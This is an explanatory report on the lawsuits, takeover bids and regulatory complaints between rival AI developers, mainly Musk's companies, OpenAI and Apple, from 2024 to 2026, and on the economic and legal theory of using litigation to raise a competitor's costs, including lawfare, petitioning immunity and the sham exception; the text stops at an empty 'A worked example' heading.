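# Lawsuits, takeover bids and regulatory complaints between rival AI developers

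## The companies, the disputes and the legal terms

Since 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models have sued one another over founding promises, trade secrets and monopoly, and have asked public officials to stop what competitors were doing. One owner tried to buy a rival's assets against its wishes. Most of the disputes are between OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now controls a competitor. By the end of 2026, he or his companies had sued OpenAI four times. Apple, Meta and Microsoft have also been involved, on various sides.

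People who worry about the dangers of AI are mostly interested in the side effects of these disputes. A lawsuit might slow down a developer that is moving too fast, but it might also lead the public to see every warning about AI as a move against a competitor, or make rivals unwilling to share what they know about a hazard. A company's motive for suing doesn't alone determine which of these effects follow, whether its claims are right, or whether it wins.

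This report covers actions by one AI developer, or a developer's owner, against another, including requests that a government act against a rival. It excludes lawsuits by users, governments and copyright holders. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* describes three of the excluded cases, which two publishers and a group of authors brought over the books used to train Musk's chatbot Grok.

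### Who is who

Nearly everyone in these disputes has at some point been someone else's colleague, backer or customer.

OpenAI is the company at the centre of these disputes. *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) puts its value at $852 billion at the time of its May 2026 trial against Musk. Sam Altman runs the company and Greg Brockman is its president. They founded it in 2015 with Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk co-chaired the first board and promised $1 billion in donations, but gave about $44 million. He left the board in February 2018, citing a possible conflict with the AI work at Tesla, his car company. OpenAI (2025), a court filing against Musk that gives only the company's side, says he left because the other founders had refused to let him control the organisation or fold it into Tesla.

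In 2023 Musk co-founded xAI, the maker of Grok. xAI later became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and took the name SpaceXAI. X Corp, which owns his social network X (formerly Twitter), has joined xAI as a plaintiff. In April 2026 Musk was asked under oath whether xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, on OpenAI's models. He called it a general practice in the industry and, when pressed, answered "Partly".

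Seven former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic competes with Musk's AI business and apparently pays him a great deal of money. In SpaceX's first earnings as a listed company, published in August 2026, a single buyer listed as "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of revenue, and the figure suggests that the buyer is Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026).

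Google owns DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders set out to rival, and has invested in Anthropic. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own large models. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the companies usually called frontier developers because they train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest outside backer. It invested its first $1 billion in 2019 as part of a deal to supply computing power. Musk named Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

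Apple has been OpenAI's co-defendant in one case while suing it in another. Apple became OpenAI's partner by building ChatGPT into its devices, and Musk's companies sued them both over that arrangement. But OpenAI also wants to sell its own devices and has hired heavily from Apple. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) describes the dispute between the two companies, in which OpenAI said that 400 people had left Apple to join it.

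### How OpenAI came to have a charity on top

Several of these actions turn on OpenAI's unusual structure, which took shape in three steps.

The founders set up OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation with charitable status under US tax law. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so people could donate to OpenAI but could not invest in it for a return. Its stated purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public".

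By 2017 the founders had concluded that progress depended on computing power costing billions of dollars a year, which was more than donations could cover. In March 2019 they announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P., controlled by the nonprofit's board. It was called a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could take profits only up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in this subsidiary.

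In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced the subsidiary with OpenAI Group PBC. This is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. OpenAI Group PBC issues ordinary shares, so returns are no longer capped. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, and Microsoft received 27%. The foundation still controls the business. OpenAI had considered ending the nonprofit's control but dropped that idea in May 2025. At the end of 2025 the foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year.

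Musk and OpenAI disagree about what to call OpenAI's restructuring. Musk says that OpenAI set out to "convert" a charity into a profit-making company. OpenAI calls that false, because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be among the richest in history. Both descriptions fit some of the facts, since the charity survived and the business under it became a much more ordinary company.

In the US, each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, is responsible for seeing that charitable assets go to charitable ends. States assign this role because a charity, unlike a normal company, has no shareholders who can sue its managers for giving its property away, and the people it exists to serve (all of humanity, in OpenAI's case) are in no position to sue. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where its founders incorporated the nonprofit, and California, where it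 has its headquarters.

Anyone, including a competitor, could write to either of the two officials with power over OpenAI's restructuring. Meta wrote to California's attorney general in December 2024, asking him to stop it. Musk instead sued, bringing a charitable trust claim, which alleged that OpenAI had taken assets given for a charitable purpose and used them for something else. California's attorney general declined to join the suit.

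### The stages of a lawsuit

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke, and asks the court for a remedy. The number of claims tends to fall as a case proceeds. Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims against OpenAI and others. The two that reached trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026).

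A defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the facts alleged, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong. xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets (confidential business information legally protected against theft) ended at this stage. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used anything confidential from the xAI employees it hired, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

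Judges often let a plaintiff amend a weak complaint, and xAI had already done so once. After a dismissal with prejudice, the plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again and can only appeal. The judge ruled against xAI in June 2026 without letting it amend again, which has much the same effect. OpenAI then asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million towards its legal fees, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

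A plaintiff who cannot wait for a trial may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that restricts what the defendant can do while the case goes on. These orders are hard to get because the plaintiff must show both a good chance of winning and a harm that money could not repair later. Musk sought one in November 2024 to block OpenAI's restructuring. In February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing the case in Oakland, California, said his claim of irreparable harm was a stretch. The restructuring closed in October 2025.

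If a case survives, it moves into discovery, when each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A subpoena, a formal command to produce documents or testify, extends that power to people outside the case, and a court can punish anyone who ignores it. Competitors have few other ways to see a rival's private correspondence. The Musk trial made public emails, diary entries and text messages from inside OpenAI, some embarrassing enough to become memes. Discovery is limited to relevant material. After SpaceXAI and Apple settled, a Texas federal court refused to let OpenAI read their agreement because it found that the terms had no bearing on the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

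The defendant can also sue the plaintiff within the same case by filing a counterclaim. OpenAI has done this twice. In April 2025 it accused Musk and xAI of a campaign of harassment that included a "sham bid" for its assets, and asked the court to stop them and make them pay for the damage. In November 2026 it accused Apple of stealing trade secrets, pressuring suppliers the two companies share, and using employment practices to "trap" staff who leave. Apple denies the accusations.

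The final stage is the trial, sometimes with an advisory jury. US law leaves certain kinds of claim to the judge, who may still seat a jury to hear the evidence but can reject its verdict. Musk's two remaining claims went to trial this way. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had missed the three-year statute of limitations, the deadline for suing. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed both claims as untimely, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In a post quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

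### The main actions, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, none of the suits in the table below had ended in a ruling that the defendant did what the plaintiff alleged. Musk's suit failed because it was filed too late, and xAI's because its pleadings were insufficient. In Texas, X Corp and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled and left the case in September 2026 (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). Neither side has disclosed the terms.

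A jury in Fort Worth will hear what remains of the Texas case in March 2027, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Apple's own suit accuses OpenAI, the hardware start-up io Products that OpenAI bought, and two former Apple employees of a coordinated scheme to take confidential information and speed up OpenAI's entry into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. The judge has set that trial for 19 July 2027, according to Sellers (2026), in *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*. Apple says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information.

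| Date | Who acted | Against whom | Means | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Musk | OpenAI, Altman | Suit in California state court | Withdrawn; federal suit followed |
| Aug 2024 | Musk | OpenAI, Altman; later Microsoft | Federal suit over founding promises | Dismissed as too late, May 2026 |
| Dec 2024 | Meta | OpenAI | Letter to California's attorney general | Restructuring went ahead, Oct 2025 |
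| Feb 2025 | Musk and co-investors | OpenAI | $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets | Rejected, Feb 2025 |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Musk, xAI | Counterclaims in Musk's federal suit | Not covered by the May 2026 verdict |
| Aug 2025 | X Corp, xAI | Apple, OpenAI | Antitrust suit in Texas | Apple settled; OpenAI trial in Mar 2027 |
| Sept 2025 | xAI | OpenAI | Trade secret suit in California | Dismissed, June 2026 |
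| July 2026 | Apple | OpenAI, io Products, two ex-employees | Trade secret suit in California | Trial in July 2027 |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Apple | Counterclaims in Apple's suit | Undecided |

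## How a legal attack raises a rival's costs

A company can lose a lawsuit and still profit from it. The case may cost a competitor money, delay a product or scare off a partner, and the company that sued may gain some of the business the competitor loses. Military lawyers studying wars and economists studying industries such as oil and coal have each explained part of how this happens.

### Lawfare

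Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the US Air Force, gave the word "lawfare" its modern meaning in a 2001 essay, defining it as "the use of law as a weapon of war". Dunlap (2009) gives what he calls the most refined definition, a strategy of using or misusing law instead of traditional military means to achieve an operational objective.

The word "lawfare" doesn't imply that either side is right or wrong. *Lawfare 101* (Dunlap, 2017) compares lawfare to a weapon that people can use for good or evil, and several of its examples are American. Early in the war in Afghanistan, the US bought up commercial satellite pictures of the country so that al-Qaeda could not buy them. In Iraq, sanctions left fewer than a third of the air force's aircraft able to fly when the coalition invaded in 2003.

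Orde Kittrie, a law professor who wrote a book on lawfare, divides it into two kinds. Instrumental lawfare means using legal tools to achieve what an army would otherwise seek by force, as with the sanctions on Iraq. Compliance-leverage disparity means exploiting the fact that the law constrains one side more than the other. An armed group that hides among civilians, for example, relies on its enemy's wish to obey the laws of war.

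Instrumental lawfare applies easily to companies. A company that wants a competitor's product off the market can outsell it or ask a judge for an injunction. A company can also sign an exclusive contract for something scarce to keep it from competitors, as the US did with the satellite pictures. Compliance-leverage disparity applies less strongly, because two companies in a US court are under the same rules, though one may have far more exposed to them. Because OpenAI has a charity, for example, its competitors could complain to two attorneys general.

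Lawsuits between companies differ from military lawfare in two ways. Companies usually share a judge, who can dismiss the claim, make the plaintiff pay fees or allow a counterclaim, whereas armies rarely do. In Dunlap's account, lawfare is appealing partly because it can replace fighting. That is usually an improvement, but replacing competition on price and quality, as a lawsuit between companies may do, usually isn't.

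There is also a risk of defining "lawfare" too broadly. A contributor to a King's College London blog argues that, outside armed conflict, it is far from clear how lawfare differs from the strategic lawsuits that human rights groups bring. A writer on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, accepts the wider use of the term, counting any strategic use of law to weaken an adversary, in peace or war, by states or anyone else, including court cases that aim to delegitimise the opponent. Most hard-fought commercial suits, including well-founded ones, would meet that definition.

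### Making a competitor's business dearer

*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sets out the economic version of the idea more exactly. It models one firm facing a group of smaller competitors. At any given price, the competitors supply part of what customers want, and the firm can sell the rest. If the competitors' costs rise, they supply less at each price, which leaves more for the firm. The firm can then sell more at the old price or the same amount at a higher one.

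Actions that raise competitors' costs often raise the firm's own costs too. Salop and Scheffman argue that the firm still gains if the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost when its output is unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm sells 100 units at $10 each, at an average cost of $8, so it makes $200. A new regulation adds $1 to its competitors' cost per unit and 30 cents to its own. If the competitors pass on the whole dollar, the price rises to $11. The firm now makes $2.70 on each unit, or $270 in all, which is 35% more than before even though its own costs rose.

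In symbols, let a be the size of the burden, p the price, D(p) the amount customers want, S(p, a) the amount competitors supply, and C(x, a) the firm's total cost of making x units. A subscript means the rate of change with respect to that variable. Increasing the burden pays if

S_a / (D_p − S_p) > C_a / x.

The left side is the rise in price when the burden grows slightly and the firm holds its output fixed. Its numerator and denominator are both negative, so the ratio is positive. The right side is the rise in the firm's average cost. The inequality is easiest to satisfy when the burden makes competitors cut output a lot but barely raises the firm's own costs, and when neither customers nor competitors respond much to a higher price. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a strategy that is unprofitable at the firm's current output may still be profitable at another.

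Before this work, economists who worried about firms hurting their rivals focused on predatory pricing, selling cheaply until a competitor quits and then raising prices. This strategy is hard to pull off because the predator loses money first and recovers it only if the competitor leaves and nobody else enters. A competitor who understands this has good reason to stay in the market.

Raising a competitor's costs avoids most of these problems. A competitor with higher costs has reason to cut output and raise prices immediately, so the firm can start to gain while the competitor is still in business. The firm doesn't need large reserves to cover a long period of losses. Raising the competitor's costs may even cost the firm almost nothing, as when it lobbies for a regulation that it already meets and its competitors don't. Salop and Scheffman's other examples include a large coal producer that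 allegedly got the miners' union to push up wages, and the *Lorain Journal*, a newspaper that sold advertising space only to businesses that promised not to advertise more on a competing radio station.

Customers don't necessarily lose when a firm raises its competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman show that the price can fall if the higher costs make competitors' supply much more responsive to price, because the firm then has more to lose by charging a high price. If the price rises enough, the competitors' profits can also rise, in which case the conduct may be closer to collusion than to predation.

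That left courts to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Krattenmaker and Salop's *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) proposed asking first whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether those higher costs allow the firm to charge more than the competitive price. They thought few claims would pass both steps. They were writing about contracts with suppliers, but the questions work for lawsuits too. When one AI company sues another, the answer to the second is less likely to be yes. If a suit forced OpenAI to raise its prices, customers could go to Anthropic or Google, so the plaintiff might do real damage to OpenAI without gaining any power over price.

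Legal bills also fit the model badly. In the model, competitors supply less because the burden raises the cost of supplying one more unit, but a $30 million legal bill is the same however many customers the defendant serves. If the defendant was already charging the most profitable price, the bill gives it no reason to change it. The bill can still matter if it drives the defendant out of the market, deters a newcomer, or uses up money that the defendant can't replace. Salop and Scheffman cite work by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showing that a victim of predatory pricing might be unable to borrow to cover its losses, even in a well-functioning capital market, because lenders have incomplete information. A young company being sued could have the same trouble borrowing.

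An injunction against a product, a partner who backs out, or engineers who turn down a job to avoid being named in a lawsuit would more plausibly damage a rich defendant, because these change what it can sell.

### What a suit is worth to the company that files it

A company deciding whether to sue would normally weigh its chance of winning, what it would win, and what the case would cost. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2005), in *Private Antitrust Litigation*, describe the incentive in those terms. Adding the benefit of a competitor's troubles gives a simple formula for the expected value of suing:

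V = pR + bH − c.

Here p is the plaintiff's chance of winning (no longer the price), R is the value of the remedy, and c is the plaintiff's cost. H is the harm the case does to the competitor whoever wins, excluding the remedy, and b is the share of H that the plaintiff gains as profit.

In a hypothetical case, a company has a 2% chance of winning $500 million by suing a competitor, so the claim is worth $10 million on average. The suit costs $30 million to bring, so the company would expect to lose $20 million and has no reason to sue for the damages alone. But if the suit does the competitor $400 million of harm through delays and lost deals, and the company gains a tenth of that amount, the extra $40 million makes the suit worth $20 million to the company.

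Now suppose that the defendant has four equal competitors instead of one. The same $40 million of extra profit is split four ways, so b falls to 0.025, the plaintiff gets only $10 million, and V is now −$10 million. The other three competitors get $10 million each without paying for the suit. Each of the four wants the suit to happen but would rather somebody else paid for it, which economists call free-riding. If the defendant had two competitors, the plaintiff would break even.

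So a hopeless suit makes most commercial sense when the plaintiff has few fellow competitors, is much larger than them, or is fighting the defendant for the same customers or staff. Competitors can also avoid free-riding by acting together. Newcomers to the Californian trucking business accused a group of established firms of doing this in the early 1970s by jointly opposing their licence applications before agencies and courts. The next section explains when such a campaign loses its legal protection. If the plaintiff's owner cares about something other than profit, the formula understates what the suit is worth to him.

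The remedy also matters a great deal. US antitrust law lets a winning plaintiff collect three times its actual damages. If the $500 million in the example were actual damages, a win would bring $1.5 billion, and a 2% chance of winning would be worth $30 million. The suit would then pay for itself even if it did the competitor no harm. The penalty for losing can be small. OpenAI has asked xAI to pay $1 million of its legal fees, and paying that much would lower V in the first version of the example from $20 million to $19 million, though a serious counterclaim would lower it much more.

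Baumol and Ordover, who wrote *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* (1985), are the economists most associated with the worry that companies use antitrust suits to stop others from competing. A company might sue to block a merger that would make its rival more efficient, to discourage price cuts, or to run up the rival's legal costs. The Cato Institute's *Private Antitrust Enforcement* reports a related complaint, that triple damages encourage nuisance suits brought to win a large settlement. Cato is a libertarian think tank and generally sceptical of antitrust law, but the arithmetic above supports the complaint whenever a plaintiff has a small chance of a very large award.

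### Asymmetric stakes

The formula leaves out the defendant's calculation, though plaintiff and defendant often have very different amounts to lose. McAfee and Vakkur (2004) point out in *The Strategic Abuse of the Antitrust Laws* that an antitrust suit can cost much more to defend than to bring. The defendant may have to justify years of business decisions, hand over tens of millions of pages of documents, and make its executives available for days or weeks of questioning under oath (depositions). When Walmart sued Visa and MasterCard, lawyers took more than 430 depositions and the parties produced five million pages before any trial.

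A win for the plaintiff may also cost the defendant more than it benefits the plaintiff. Suppose an injunction would be worth $500 million to the plaintiff but would cost the defendant $5 billion by disrupting its whole business. If the plaintiff has a 2% chance of winning, its claim is worth $10 million to it, but the defendant faces an expected loss of $100 million. The defendant could sensibly pay several times what the claim is worth to the plaintiff to settle it.

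McAfee and Vakkur point to some large settlements. The computer maker Digital Equipment threatened the chip maker Intel with antitrust action in 1997. As part of the settlement, Intel paid $700 million for a chip factory and guaranteed Digital discounts on Intel chips. Microsoft paid AOL $750 million in 2003, sixteen months after AOL sued. AOL had sued after the US government won a finding that Microsoft broke the law, so these sums don't show that the claims were weak.

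High stakes can also work against a plaintiff with a good case. Erik Hovenkamp and Steven Salop have modelled suits in which a small firm accuses a dominant one of shutting it out of the market. The dominant firm usually has more to lose than the small firm has to gain, so it spends more on the case, and the plaintiff wins less often than it should. The same defendant that would overpay to settle a nuisance suit might therefore outspend a plaintiff with a real grievance, so its willingness to settle or fight is poor evidence of whether it did anything wrong.

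McAfee and Vakkur list seven strategic uses of antitrust suits: extracting money from a successful rival, changing the terms of a contract, punishing a firm that won't cooperate, answering an existing lawsuit, fending off a hostile takeover, discouraging a new entrant, and stopping a successful firm from competing hard. Not all of these uses are abusive. The tobacco company Conwood, whose suit they cite as an example of extracting money, won $1.05 billion at trial and kept it on appeal. In another of their cases, over ski passes in Aspen, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the plaintiff. McAfee and Vakkur accept that courts decide such cases on the merits and not on motive.

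McAfee and colleagues tried to work out in advance which suits deserve suspicion. In their model, a rival either cuts its own costs, which helps customers, or raises everyone else's costs, which hurts customers. They assume the two acts move the price by equal amounts in opposite directions, and ask which one a competitor would pay more to stop. In a market of three firms, only a firm with more than half the market loses more when a rival raises others' costs. A smaller firm loses more when its rival becomes more efficient, so it has more to gain by suing over the act that helps customers.

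McAfee and colleagues conclude that in a concentrated market, a small firm's suit against a dominant one is more likely to be strategic than a suit in the other direction. xAI's antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI, which a later section covers, is roughly a case of a small firm suing dominant ones. But the conclusion considers only how much the plaintiff wants to win, not its chance of winning, which McAfee and colleagues accept is presumably lower when the rival's conduct was good for customers. If courts can distinguish such conduct reasonably well from conduct that harms customers, small firms will learn not to sue over it.

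They also find that suits become more suspect as the number of firms grows, because an act that raises everyone's costs also burdens the plaintiff's other competitors, which reduces the harm to the plaintiff. Free-riding has the opposite effect, because each firm gains less from merely burdening the defendant when there are more competitors.

### What competitors have sued over

The evidence on how often companies use legal attacks to raise rivals' costs is thin and rather old. *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws* (Snyder and Kauper, 1991) draws on records of 1,935 private antitrust suits filed in five federal court districts between 1973 and 1983. In suits where the records show how the two sides were related, about a third of the plaintiffs were the defendant's competitors.

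Snyder and Kauper examined 74 suits in which competitors alleged "horizontal" restraints, such as agreements among rivals to fix prices or divide up markets. They found these suits strange because a company outside a price-fixing agreement benefits from the high prices and can pick up extra sales. When they read the files, only four of the 74 suits seemed to involve such an agreement. Half of the suits, 37, were about exclusion, with plaintiffs saying that they couldn't get supplies, couldn't get into shops, had lost out to an exclusive contract, or faced a rival selling below cost.

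An exclusion claim could be right only if the market was concentrated enough for someone to have power over price and was hard for new firms to enter. Only a small minority of the suits seemed to meet both conditions. Two of the ten suits about access to shops and other outlets did, but virtually none of the 13 about exclusive contracts did. In one suit, a wine merchant accused the supermarket chain Safeway of restricting its access to retail outlets, but the merchant had actually complained because Safeway opened its own liquor stores.

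The suits didn't go well for the plaintiffs, as the outcomes for horizontal cases show:

| How the case ended | Competitors' suits (67) | Other plaintiffs' suits (183) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 37% | 21% |
| Ended by agreement before trial, usually for little or nothing | 27% | 40% |
| Settled | 9% | 24% |
| Decided by a court | 27% | 15% |

Courts decided 18 of the competitors' suits, and ten of those ended in summary judgment for the defendant, meaning that the judge ruled on the evidence without a trial. The only large settlement that became public was $16.6 million, in the camera company GAF's suit against Kodak.

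These numbers are evidence against the idea that competitors' suits are an easy way to extract money, at least in this group. They are weaker evidence on whether the suits raised rivals' costs, because Snyder and Kauper didn't measure what the defendants spent, what business they lost or whether the plaintiffs gained any of it. H and b in the formula therefore remain unknown. Snyder and Kauper also picked a category in which competitors' claims looked odd from the start, so competitors' suits in general could be better than these, and they had to judge many of the cases from incomplete files.

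Snyder and Kauper were still worried enough to propose abolishing private antitrust suits by competitors and having public officials sue on behalf of the few who deserved it. They doubted that existing rules could screen out undeserving suits. In a 1977 case about bowling alleys, the Supreme Court had ruled that a plaintiff must show "antitrust injury", harm of the kind that the antitrust laws exist to prevent. Losing sales to a more efficient rival doesn't count. Competitors' share of the horizontal suits fell from 28% before the ruling to 20% after it, but the change in the mix of plaintiffs was too small to rule out chance.

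Page and Blair (1992), in *Controlling the Competitor Plaintiff in Antitrust Litigation*, replied that Snyder and Kauper had looked too early. Hardly anyone thought the bowling alley ruling was important when it came out, and the courts spent the next decade or so working out what it meant. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had made summary judgment easier to get. In one survey of reported antitrust conspiracy decisions after 1986, judges granted it 64 times and refused it 13, though Page and Blair concede that judges are more likely to write an opinion when they grant it. Plaintiffs filed 1,457 private antitrust suits in 1980 and 521 in 1990.

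Page and Blair also observe that no rule can stop someone from filing a baseless suit. The law can make the expected gain smaller than the expected cost by ending bad cases early and punishing the people who bring them. They seem right, and the large fall in filings is hard to reconcile with Snyder and Kauper's fear that competitors could easily get around the rules by how they worded their complaints. Still, summary judgment normally comes after some discovery. A plaintiff that wants to see a competitor's documents, or to occupy its executives for a year, may have done so by the time it loses.

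### How far to trust the theory

Many antitrust scholars think the idea of raising rivals' costs wasn't much of a discovery. Page and Blair list several, among them Wesley Liebeler, who argued that the idea adds little or nothing to what antitrust lawyers already knew about exclusion. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge and antitrust scholar, complained that Krattenmaker and Salop gave no example in which one could be confident that a firm had raised its rivals' costs and then profited by charging more.

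Scheffman helped invent the theory of raising rivals' costs. His later paper with Higgins, *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, defends the theory's logic but concedes that economists had spent two decades refining models when they should have been collecting evidence. Almost anything a successful company does will hurt its competitors, including making a better product, and the theory gives little help in distinguishing this harm from the harm done by anticompetitive conduct. Rivals who lose out complain in both cases, so anyone who looks for examples will find many false ones.

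As a young FTC economist in 1980, Scheffman had to find a theory to support the claim that the big oil companies were squeezing independent petrol sellers by buying up crude oil. He found one, and it was the start of his work on raising rivals' costs. But when he looked at the figures, he found that the independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them more and more petrol. Anyone who says that a lawsuit is crippling an AI company should probably first check whether the company is losing market share.

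The theory has had some successes. Scheffman and Higgins accept a later study by Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, who found detailed evidence that Standard Oil had built its monopoly partly by raising its rivals' costs. Scheffman was also an expert witness for JTC Petroleum, a road-surfacing company that said its competitors had arranged for suppliers to refuse to sell it road sealant. An appeals court that included Easterbrook ruled that JTC should have a trial. The alleged conspirators had been paying the suppliers between 3% and 18% more than surfacing companies in the neighbouring region paid, which looked like payment for refusing to sell to JTC. Even so, each of these cases needed a great deal of specific evidence to be convincing. Easterbrook later recommended leaving the theory to academics for the foreseeable future.

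Scheffman and Higgins found no convincing evidence that raising rivals' costs had been a serious problem in general, except where a company did it by misusing courts, regulators or the patent system. That exception covers most of the tactics that AI companies have used. Scheffman and Higgins argue that antitrust enforcers should give such misuse more attention. A company can get a competitor excluded this way at little cost to itself, because the government does the excluding.

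Unfortunately, these are also the cases where courts are most reluctant to apply antitrust law. One of the more plausible complaints in Snyder and Kauper's sample came from the car rental company Budget, which accused its larger rivals of bribing airport officials to control the limited counter space inside terminals. Budget lost because the court held that petitioning immunity protected the rivals' efforts to influence how the airports allocated the space.

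## When the law protects an attack and when it punishes one

Budget's case failed because of a rule that protects most tactics AI companies have used against one another. In the US, a company generally doesn't violate antitrust law by asking a court, a legislature or an official to act, even if it only wants to ruin a competitor. Lawyers call this petitioning immunity, or the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after the two cases that established it.

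### Petitioning immunity

*Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc* (1961) grew out of a fight between railroads and truckers over long-distance freight. A group of railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for stricter laws on heavy trucks, and the firm made much of its material look like the spontaneous views of independent citizens. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The truckers sued, and the trial judge found that the railroads had lobbied only to destroy them as competitors. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for the railroads.

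The justices reasoned that representative government depends on people being free to tell it what they want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. They added that people who hope to gain from a government decision probably supply much of the information that officials need to make it. This is surely true of AI, because a company that trains large models can recognise a rival's shortcuts better than most officials can and has more to gain from reporting them. The justices held that antitrust law didn't forbid the deception in the campaign, which they called reprehensible and which the truckers had also used.

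In *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal producers of conspiring to drive small producers out of business. The union and the large producers had, among other things, persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. The trial judge told the jury that this lobbying was illegal if its purpose was to get rid of small producers. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that joint lobbying is lawful "regardless of intent or purpose", even as part of a larger scheme that breaks the law, and that the small company could not collect damages for what the Secretary had done.

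The immunity covered only the lobbying. The union could still be liable for agreeing with the large producers to impose their wage scale on everyone else, and a judge could admit the lobbying as evidence of the purpose of that agreement. So if an AI company wrote to an attorney general about a rival while organising a boycott of it, the letter would be immune, but a court might admit it as evidence of the boycott's purpose.

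An early critique in the Michigan Law Review, *Antitrust's Newest Quagmire*, warned that businesses might read the two decisions as protecting conduct they had previously avoided.

### The sham exception

In 1961 the Supreme Court left one exception to this immunity. A company loses it if its appeal to government is "a mere sham" to cover a direct attempt to interfere with a competitor's business. The test is whether the company wants the government's decision or just the trouble that comes with asking for it. McAfee and Vakkur describe a newcomer's failed antitrust suit against a billboard company that controlled over 95% of its local market and had lobbied the city to restrict new billboards. The lobbying wasn't a sham, because the company wanted the restrictions. By the same reasoning, Meta's letter asking California to stop OpenAI's restructuring would be protected even if Meta's reasons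 were entirely selfish.

The Californian truckers' case, mentioned in the previous section, gave the exception some force. According to the newcomers, the established firms opposed nearly every licence application "with or without probable cause", paid for this from a joint fund that each supported in proportion to its income, and made sure the newcomers knew about it. In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Supreme Court confirmed that petitioning immunity extends to courts and agencies, but held that a firm can lose it through a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims. The Court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the accusations were true.

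They also held that the immunity for misrepresentation in politics doesn't extend to courts and agencies deciding individual cases. It isn't obvious whether an attorney general reviewing a charity's restructuring is engaged in politics in this sense or deciding an individual case. *Noerr-Pennington*, a law journal article, calls for clearer rules because agencies often do both.

Lower courts then disagreed about whether a single suit with some merit could be a sham. The case that settled the question began in 1983, when Columbia Pictures and seven other film studios sued a Palm Springs hotel for renting videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The hotel counterclaimed that the copyright suit was a sham. The studios lost the copyright claim, but other courts had ruled for copyright owners in similar cases, so a reasonable studio could have thought it had a chance of winning.

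In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled for the studios and set out a test with two parts:

1. The suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits".
2. Only if it is baseless may a court consider motive, and ask whether the plaintiff was using the legal process itself, as opposed to its outcome, to interfere with a competitor's business.

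A suit that wins is therefore never a sham, and one that loses usually isn't either. The justices refused to let the hotel investigate whether the studios stood to win too little to justify the cost of suing, and whether they had sued mainly for the damage the case would do along the way. In the previous section's formula, V = pR + bH − c, a court can't consider bH until it has decided that p is close to zero.

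Justices John Paul Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but thought the definition too generous to plaintiffs. A company might realistically expect trivial success in a suit that was still unreasonable to bring, such as one costing $10 million to recover $5,000.

### A worked example

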